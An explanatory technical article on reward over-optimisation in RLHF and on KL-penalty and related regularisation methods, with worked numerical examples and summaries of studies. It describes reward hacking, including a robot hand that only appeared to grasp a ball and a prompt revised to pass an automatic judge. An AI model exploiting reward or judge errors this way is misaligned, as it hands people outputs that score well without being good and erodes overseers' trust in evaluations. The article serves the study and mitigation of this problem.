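# Behaviour-Regularised Policy Optimisation: Keeping RLHF Near Responses the Reward Model Knows

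## How training from human feedback works and where its reward goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to earn high scores from that second model. The method became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. By 2026 it was one part of post-training, the techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training on web text, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes. The score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. It is least reliable on responses unlike those that people compared, and reinforcement learning tends to find such responses. Behaviour regularisation is a family of methods that discourage the language model from producing them.

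### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then samples the next token from that distribution. After only its initial training, a model simply continues text. In Lambert's example, such a model might respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

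Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by imitation. The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained its GPT-3 model to reproduce those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The later stages of training start from the resulting model. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is a policy, written π, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

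Imitation shows a model only what to write, while comparisons also show it what to avoid. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Two contractors comparing the same pair agreed about 73% of the time.

The reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is a language model whose final layer outputs a single score, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the probability of a preference to a difference in scores:

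P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. For each pair in which people preferred y₁, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the human choice is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so training pushes hard to reverse the order.

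This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. OpenAI set the arbitrary zero point so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged a score of 0. The loss includes only responses in the dataset, so it does not directly constrain the scores the fitted network gives to any others.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the last stage, the policy generates responses to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores them without human involvement. A learning algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since one score covers a response of perhaps several hundred tokens, the algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

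Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, set the problem out token by token. The state s is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. The action a is the next token. The reward arrives with the final token. The value function V(s) is the total reward that the policy will collect on average if it continues from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same average once the policy has chosen token a. Their difference is the advantage:

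A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If a half-written response leads to an average final score of 1.0, and the next token raises that average to 1.4, the token has an advantage of 0.4 and training increases its probability. The true averages are unknown, so another network learns to estimate V from the scores of sampled responses. An error in the final score therefore affects the estimated advantages of the tokens that led to it. Many implementations simplify this by treating a whole response as one action.

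For this stage, InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO samples a batch of behaviour from the current policy and uses it to adjust the policy several times. Too large an adjustment can wreck the policy, so PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability when sampled, and gives no further credit for pushing that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

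The band applies to one batch. The next batch uses a new band around the updated policy, so many small steps can still carry the policy far from π_ref. Limiting the total distance requires a separate term in the objective, usually a KL penalty.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is the quality people want. Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between proxy and true reward to reward models, to rules that check the final answer to a mathematics problem, and to language models prompted to act as judges.

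Errors in a proxy reward cause harm when they favour some responses over others. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every response correctly, so choosing by that score is as good as choosing by quality. Wahi also describes a production system in which an automatic judge assessed the reasons given for reported defects. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using words the judge tended to pass, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

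Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward, and asking people to judge every response at every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this with a synthetic set-up that most later experiments copy. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of responses in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score at each stage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a larger version, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

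This set-up lets researchers measure the true reward easily and exactly by assuming that the labels match what people really want. Gao and colleagues name this assumption as the set-up's main limitation. A method's success against a gold model is evidence that it copes with a proxy's failure to copy its labeller, but not that it copes with labels that misrepresent what people want.

### Why the score fails on unfamiliar responses

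A reward model is trained on a particular collection of responses. Responses similar to these are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The reward model's error on OOD responses is called extrapolation error. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it adds anything. They had seen policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

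More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, all between responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. It approximates human preferences on those responses as well as it can. Once reinforcement learning changes the policy, the responses change too, and a different reward model would generally approximate preferences better on the new ones. Similarly, the straight line that best fits the left half of a curve fits the right half poorly, however many points one collects on the left. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems safe for any real one.

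Dai and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy directly. They divided the responses a policy produced during RLHF into supported and unsupported ones, counting a response as unsupported if it contained any token that the reward model's training data did not support in that context. They paired each response with one the initial model had written for the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy ranked the two in the same order as the gold model. It did so for 75.91% of the supported responses and 58.10% of the unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

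### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

If a reward model overrates some responses and underrates others by the same amount, its errors average out to zero. They stop averaging out once something selects for high scores. Imagine a hundred responses that are all equally good, each worth exactly 5. The reward model gives each one a score of 5 plus a random error, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the hundred scores will be about 7.5 on average. The response that earned it is still worth 5, and it came first only because its error was the largest. A wider search makes matters worse:

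| Responses to choose from | Average top score | True quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 8.9 | 5 |

This is the winner's curse, known in the study of decisions as the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the idea to management and decision-making research of the 1970s and 1980s, and applies it to any procedure that fits a model of an objective and then optimises against that model. The effect is smaller when more of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality as (1 − h²)σκ when candidates are measured with unbiased noise. Here σ is the spread of the scores, κ is how far the top score typically lies above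 the average, in units of σ, and h² is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. For the hundred equal responses, h² is 0, so the entire lead of 2.5 points is error.

Responses differ in quality, so some of the gain from selection is usually real. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy is real. Under these assumptions, the true reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. In their experiments, the gold score eventually fell, which independent normal noise cannot explain. They attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution.

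A small change to the example shows how true quality can decline. A thousand familiar responses are each worth 5, and the reward model scores them with errors whose standard deviation is 0.5. A thousand unfamiliar responses are each worth 4, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest familiar score will be about 6.6 and the highest unfamiliar score about 10.5. Selecting the highest score therefore almost always picks an unfamiliar response, and the true quality of the selected response drops from 5 to 4, even though the reward model is unbiased on both groups and on average ranks them correctly. Even with just ten unfamiliar responses among the thousand familiar ones, an unfamiliar response would score highest about six times in ten.

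Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, although it does not literally list responses and pick the top one. An overrated response has a positive advantage, so the policy produces it and similar responses more often, and the error has more influence with each round. Errors on underrated responses matter less and less, because those responses become rarer and drop out of the samples. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two of them initially make up 98% of the model's output, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third is the worst and has a probability of 2%, but a spurious feature earns it the highest score. The reward model would look informative if checked on typical outputs, yet strong optimisation shifts probability onto the third output.

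The same problem occurs outside language models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which a fitted model is accurate and well calibrated on randomised data and passes a test on separate data. However, the decision it recommends lies where data are sparse and has none of the predicted benefit. Ordinary validation accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will behave once a policy trains against it.

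Aouad and colleagues ask how much real improvement a set of comparisons can support. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and a policy chooses among the responses after seeing M comparisons. A response that appears in no comparison has only average expected quality, whatever its score, so choosing it brings no expected gain. The largest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of log M, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the maximum by only about 40%. Independence is a severe assumption, because real reward models generalise between similar responses. The predicted curve still accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward when the labels had no noise, although a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well.

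### Errors on familiar responses

Distance from the training data is only one source of error. Wahi stresses that a proxy may already be badly wrong close to where the policy starts, and optimisation can then exploit the error by concentrating probability locally. Dai and colleagues' results show both problems. The proxy misjudged about 42% of pairs on unsupported responses and about 24% on supported ones. Some of those pairs were probably near-ties, where a mistake matters little.

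Errors on familiar responses have several causes. Longer answers may be rated higher in the comparisons because informative answers tend to be longer, and a reward model that learns to reward length will then overrate ordinary padding. People also mislabel responses, and a reward model that learns their labels correctly will reproduce their mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Keeping a policy near familiar responses does not correct these errors.

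### What behaviour regularisation changes

Behaviour regularisation is aimed at extrapolation error. It leaves the reward model as it is and changes what the policy trains to do: earn a high score, but with responses that the reward model has some basis for judging. In its most common form the policy maximises

average proxy reward − λ × distance

where the penalty weight λ sets how much score a unit of distance costs. Other methods forbid certain tokens outright or lower their estimated value.

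The methods differ in what they keep the policy near. The usual choice is the reference policy π_ref, which is convenient because developers already have it. This choice is reasonable when π_ref wrote the responses that people compared, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT. The alternative is the reward model's training data, represented by a behaviour policy b(a|s), which gives the probability of each next token in those data. The two choices differ when the comparisons include responses from other models, since the reward model may then be reliable on responses that π_ref would hardly ever write.

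They also differ in how they measure nearness. A penalty can grow with the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, or with the ratio itself, which penalises large departures far more heavily. A support constraint only requires that a token occur in the data at all, so a policy may use a rare token from the data any number of times.

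## The KL penalty and what it measures

The KL penalty is the standard form of behaviour regularisation in RLHF, and most alternatives modify it. It measures how far the policy is from the reference policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log ratio of the probabilities the two policies assign to a response.

### The objective for responses and for tokens

For a prompt x, the policy maximises

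E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses y that the policy itself writes, r(x, y) is the proxy reward, and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is in nats. If a policy produces only responses that together have a probability of one tenth under the reference policy, and makes each of them ten times as likely, its divergence from the reference policy is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical.

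Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training estimates the divergence from the responses the policy samples. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. PPO can therefore subtract a separate cost at each token,

λ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

and add the reward model's score at the last one. InstructGPT's training used this form. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.05. The log-ratio is 2.3, and with λ = 0.05 the token costs 0.12 points of reward. A token that the policy has made rarer has a negative log-ratio and earns a small bonus when it does appear, although the average over the policy's own output is never negative.

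The value of λ means little by itself, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues scaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses, but runs with the same λ and different random seeds still sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy. In some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let λ vary. Each update multiplied λ by a number between 0.98 and 1.02, raising it when the distance was above the target and lowering it when the distance was below.

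### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / λ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To derive the solution, take logarithms of this formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

Substituting this expression into the objective cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves

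λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore largest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens only when π = π*.

A very large λ keeps the policy at π_ref, and a λ close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes a connection with Bayesian inference, in which π_ref is the prior belief about which response to give and exp(r/λ) is the evidence that updates it.

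Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x):

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = (π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / λ)

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain reward hacking in image generators. A difference in proxy reward between two outputs shifts their relative probability by the same amount whether the difference is genuine or an error. If two outputs have the same proxy reward but one is far rarer under the reference policy, that one stays far rarer at the optimum, however good it is. The penalty therefore holds back outputs that the reference policy seldom produces, whether they are good or bad.

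Real training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested a case with a known reward, a classifier's score for how positive a text was. They estimated the optimum by reweighting many samples from the reference policy. After training on 2 million samples, their policies scored clearly below the optimum at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### An example with three responses

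Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One is plain, one is better, and one is an exploit that the reward model badly overrates.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| Better | 0.299 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 10 | −5 |

With λ = 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e¹⁰, which gives 0.70, 0.81 and 22.03. Their sum, Z, is 23.54. The exploit's share is 22.03 / 23.54, or about 94%. Other values of λ give these optimal policies:

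| λ | Plain | Better | Exploit | KL in nats | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 94% | 6.2 | 9.39 | −4.64 |
| 2 | 52% | 37% | 11% | 0.44 | 1.47 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 61% | 36% | 2.4% | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 6.5 | 66% | 33% | 0.4% | 0.006 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Reference policy | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The best average true reward that any λ reaches is about 0.31, barely above the reference policy's 0.29. A policy that always gave the better response would have a true reward of 1 and would be only log(1 / 0.299), or about 1.2 nats, from the reference policy. The KL-regularised optimum at that distance, with λ at about 1.66, gives the exploit a quarter of the time and has a true reward of about −0.9. The distance alone therefore does not show whether a policy has moved towards good responses or towards exploits.

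The exploit wins at λ = 1 because the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes rarer under the reference policy. Always giving a response incurs a penalty of λ log(1 / π_ref). For a one-in-a-thousand response, that is 6.9 points, less than the 10 points of proxy reward the exploit earns. If the exploit were ten times rarer, the penalty would rise by only 2.3 points.

The penalty keeps a rare response unlikely when the reward model's overestimate is small compared with λ log(1 / π_ref). For example, if the exploit's proxy reward were 3 instead of 10, its probability at the λ = 1 optimum would be only 1.3%, and the average true reward would rise to 0.46.

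### Why PPO's clipping does not replace the penalty

PPO's clipping restricts each update relative to π_t, the policy that wrote the current batch, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many updates. If each batch raised a token's probability by 20%, the most that a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 allows, the probability would climb from 0.001 to about 0.85 in 37 batches. Ziegler and colleagues trained with PPO and still relied on the KL penalty, because optimising the sentiment score without it would lead to incoherent text.

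He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two mechanisms get in each other's way. An update has to stay close to both π_t and π_ref, and the overlap between those two neighbourhoods shrinks as training carries π_t away from π_ref. They replace the separate mechanisms with two KL penalties, giving a weight of αλ to the distance from π_ref and (1 − α)λ to the distance from π_t, where α lies between 0 and 1. The optimum for one round is then proportional to

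π_ref(y|x)^α π_t(y|x)^(1−α) exp(A(x, y) / λ)

where A(x, y) is the response's reward minus the current policy's average. On prompts that tested helpfulness, with another language model as the judge, PPO with both penalties beat the initial model in 88% of comparisons, against 81% for standard PPO.

The formula also shows that the penalty on distance from π_ref limits the total distance the policy moves. If the rounds converge, the new policy equals π_t, and solving for it gives a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r / (αλ)). This is the ordinary KL-regularised optimum with a penalty weight of αλ. The penalty on distance from π_t affects the intermediate policies but not this final one.

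### Where the penalty came from

KL-control, a branch of control theory, regularises a policy using its KL divergence from a given distribution. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied it to chatbots trained on a fixed record of 14,232 exchanges with people. The researchers calculated rewards without a learned reward model, mostly from users' replies, using signs such as positive sentiment, laughter and long conversations.

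Jaques and colleagues worried that training would favour words whose future reward the chatbot's network overestimated, typically words that the recorded conversations covered poorly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the chatbot would try those words and correct the estimate, but here it could not hold new conversations during training. They therefore penalised divergence from a model they had already trained on dialogue. For each word, their objective added the log-probability under this earlier model, which favoured choices that were "realistic, and likely to be in the batch". It also subtracted the log-probability under the new policy, which kept the output varied. A chatbot trained without the penalty asked a question at every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. People rated its fluency 2.36 out of 7, against 3.24 for a version with the penalty.

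Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the penalty when training GPT-2 against a reward model learned from human comparisons. They gave three reasons for it. It encouraged varied output, and it kept the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid". It was also part of the task definition, because people judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

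A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. They again argued that the penalty encourages variety, adding that it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. They also stated explicitly that the penalty ensures outputs are not "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training".

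Their policies' distance from the reference policy depended heavily on λ. In three runs using 1.3-billion-parameter policies and the same reward model, weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving λ increased the distance fivefold. At 19 nats, a typical summary is about 180 million times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. For a 48-token summary, this means each token is only about 1.5 times as likely on average.

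### Distance from the reference policy and distance from the data

For the penalty to keep the policy near responses in the reward model's training data, π_ref must have written those responses or similar ones. Ziegler and colleagues met this condition when they collected all their comparisons before reinforcement learning, because the reference policy wrote every continuation that people judged. Ackermann and colleagues describe this arrangement as the standard recipe.

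Stiennon and colleagues' data did not meet it. They collected comparisons throughout the project from whatever models they had, "in the spirit of exploratory research". They trained their final reward models on about 64,700 comparisons. Only about 650 of these, or 1%, included a summary from the main run's 6.7-billion-parameter reference policy. About 44% included a summary written by a Reddit user.

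In the final run with 1.3 billion parameters, the penalty discouraged some summaries for being far from the reference policy, even though the reward model had been trained on many like them. Nearly 8,300 of the comparisons, about an eighth of the reward model's training data, were between summaries from policies 9.4 or 19.0 nats away from that run's reference policy.

These counts show where the summaries came from but not how much they differed. Many came from earlier supervised models trained on the same Reddit posts and probably resembled the reference policies' own summaries. The mismatch could be much larger when a developer trains a reward model on public comparisons between responses from unrelated models.

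The mismatch can also make the penalty too weak. If the reference policy often produces a kind of response that is missing from the comparisons, the policy can produce it too without penalty, even though the reward model's scores for it are unreliable.

A smaller gap remains even when the reference policy wrote every response in the data. People see only a handful of samples for each prompt, while π_ref gives some probability to far more responses. If people rank nine samples, a response with a probability of 0.001 has less than a 1% chance of being among them. The exploit in the three-response example could easily have been missing from every comparison.

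Jaques and colleagues had already faced the problem of mixed data, since their conversations came from more than 40 chatbots. One variant of their method measured distance from a weighted average of several models, with weights that could reflect how much of the data each model had produced. This average describes the data more closely than any single model does, but it made no clear difference in their tests. Raters gave this version a total score of 14.4 and the single-model version 14.7, each with a margin of nearly 2 points.

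### How distance from the data amplifies errors

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on the harm that reward errors can do. Reward shift is their term for the change between the responses that trained the reward model and those that the policy now writes. Let D_train be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's data, and let D_π be the distribution when the policy responds. The average error of the proxy reward on the policy's responses is then at most

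√(1 + χ²(D_π ‖ D_train)) × (root-mean-square error on D_train)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², depends on the square of the probability ratio. The bound follows from rewriting the average error under D_π as an average under D_train, with each response's error weighted by the ratio of its two probabilities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors.

In the three-response example, suppose that D_train is the reference policy's distribution. The reward model is wrong only about the exploit, by 15 points, and the exploit makes up 0.1% of the data, so the root-mean-square error on D_train is only 0.47. At λ = 1 the multiplier is about 30, which gives an upper bound of 14.0 on the average error. The actual average error is also 14.0, because all of the error is on the one response that the policy has made common. If the errors were spread across many responses,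 the average error would usually be below the bound.

The relevant distribution in this bound is the reward model's training distribution, D_train. Tang and colleagues use the same symbol for the policy in the KL term and the policy that collected the comparisons, and they allow it to be a mixture of several models. In practice, the KL term usually measures divergence from one supervised fine-tuned model, and a small divergence from that model does not imply a small multiplier. If the policy produces responses that never occur under D_train, the multiplier is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

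Prompts can shift as well. Tang and colleagues show that the multiplier is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. A KL penalty on responses can reduce only the response factor, so it does not help when users ask about subjects that the comparisons never covered.

### Clipped estimates of the penalty

When the KL divergence is estimated from samples, a few responses with extreme log-ratios can make the estimate noisy and training unstable. A common remedy is to replace any log-ratio above a threshold τ with τ, and any below −τ with −τ. This is separate from PPO's clipping of each update.

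Tang and colleagues find that a lower clipping threshold reduces the noise but changes the objective. The resulting error is at most λ times the average amount that clipping removes, and more samples do not reduce it. They propose a threshold that balances the two effects. With one response per prompt and 95% confidence, their formula would clip about 19% of the log-ratios for 1,000 prompts and about 2% for 100,000.

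That rule minimises a bound on the error in estimating the intended objective from a finite sample. It does not account for which responses benefit from clipping, and the largest positive log-ratios belong to the responses whose probability has grown most. With λ = 1.5 in the three-response example, the optimal policy under the exact penalty gives the exploit a probability of 38%. Clipping at τ = 5 caps the exploit's penalty at 7.5 points, however common it becomes, and raises its optimal probability to 91%.

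## What experiments show about the KL penalty and reward exploitation

Experimental results on the KL penalty are mixed. In the best-known study, a penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the reference policy. In other studies, policies trained with a penalty were far better than policies trained without one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers held fixed when comparing policies.

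### True reward as distance grows

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Using their synthetic set-up, with policies that mostly had 1.2 billion parameters, they optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, with λ set to zero in all but one experiment. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and only the one with the highest proxy reward counts. The KL divergence of this procedure from the original policy has a simple formula:

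KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Taking the best of 16 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 to 5.9 nats and the best of 60,000 to 10.0 nats.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found two curves that fit the gold score well. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the initial policy is

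best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on values up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold at very small distances, because its slope approaches infinity as d approaches zero.

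Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

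KL distances are comparable only within one method, since reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, such as by preferring one synonym to another, and every such change adds to the divergence.

The KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks can differ even between two reinforcement learning algorithms. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small policy against one reward model without a KL penalty. With PPO, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of 27 nats. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces PPO's value network with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. With GRPO, the gold reward reached a slightly higher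 peak at 39 nats, so a limit of 27 nats would have stopped training before this peak.

### Why the penalty resembled early stopping

In their one experiment with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, λ, and kept the policy and the reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. A heavier penalty made the gold score level off earlier in training. But when they plotted the gold score against KL divergence instead of training steps, the runs followed the same curve for every λ they tried.

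This is why they compared the penalty to early stopping, which means ending a run before the true reward declines. Suppose the gold score peaks at 10 nats. A run without a penalty passes through 10 nats, and a developer can stop it there. A run with a suitable penalty settles at 10 nats. If the gold score depends only on distance, the two policies are equally good. λ determines where on the curve the policy ends up but doesn't change the curve.

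The proxy score did depend on λ. At the same distance, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without, but its gold score was no higher. This is unsurprising because the KL-regularised optimum has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at its distance, and nothing in the objective ensures that the extra proxy reward comes with a higher gold score.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be especially sensitive to training settings, most of which they had left at their defaults. Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO's limit on each update slowed the drift away from the reference policy. They could not explain why this indirect constraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did.

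### How far the data let a policy go

Choosing λ or a stopping point requires some idea of where the true reward will peak. Aouad and colleagues relate this to M, the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Let K be the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. In their model of independent, normally distributed rewards, the average gain in true reward is then at most

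σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the fraction of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. Ignoring constants, the gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K). With a small budget, distance limits the gain. Once K passes the logarithm of the data, the comparisons limit it, and a larger budget no longer helps.

The proof derives a limit from K and another from M, and the smaller one applies. For the limit from K, the reference policy picks responses without regard to their reward, so the reward it earns is normally distributed. A standard inequality from information theory restricts how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. In this case it gives, for every positive number t,

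gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This argument doesn't depend on the reward model, so the limit holds even for a perfect one.

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Since rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response. The best that a policy could do is pick the highest-reward response of those 2pM, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

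The table shows the limit from the data when p = 1.

| Comparisons, M | Useful KL budget, log(1 + 2M) | Largest gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.4 |

Ten times the data supports at most log 10, or about 2.3, more nats. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the responses completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. The square root halves the logarithm, so under this scheme ten times the data supports about 1.15 more nats.

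They advise developers to scale K with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Beyond that point, their bound levels off but does not fall. The ideal proxy in the proof gives an average score to every response missing from the data. A real reward model may give such a response a very high score, and the true reward can then decline, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

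To test the predicted effect of M, Aouad and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write responses to 1,000 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs of responses per prompt, and the researchers trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 (8.0 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. They repeated the analysis for the KL-regularised optimum, reweighting the sampled responses by exp(r/λ).

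The square root of log M fitted the peak gold reward closely, but the comparison with other curves is more informative. These are the results for the smallest proxy with best-of-n and labels without noise:

| Curve fitted to peak gold reward | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The returns to data clearly diminish fast, but the evidence for the square-root form is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over that range it is almost a linear function of log M. The square-root curve predicted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. When random noise reversed a third of the labels, the square-root curve accounted for about 95 to 96% of the variation.

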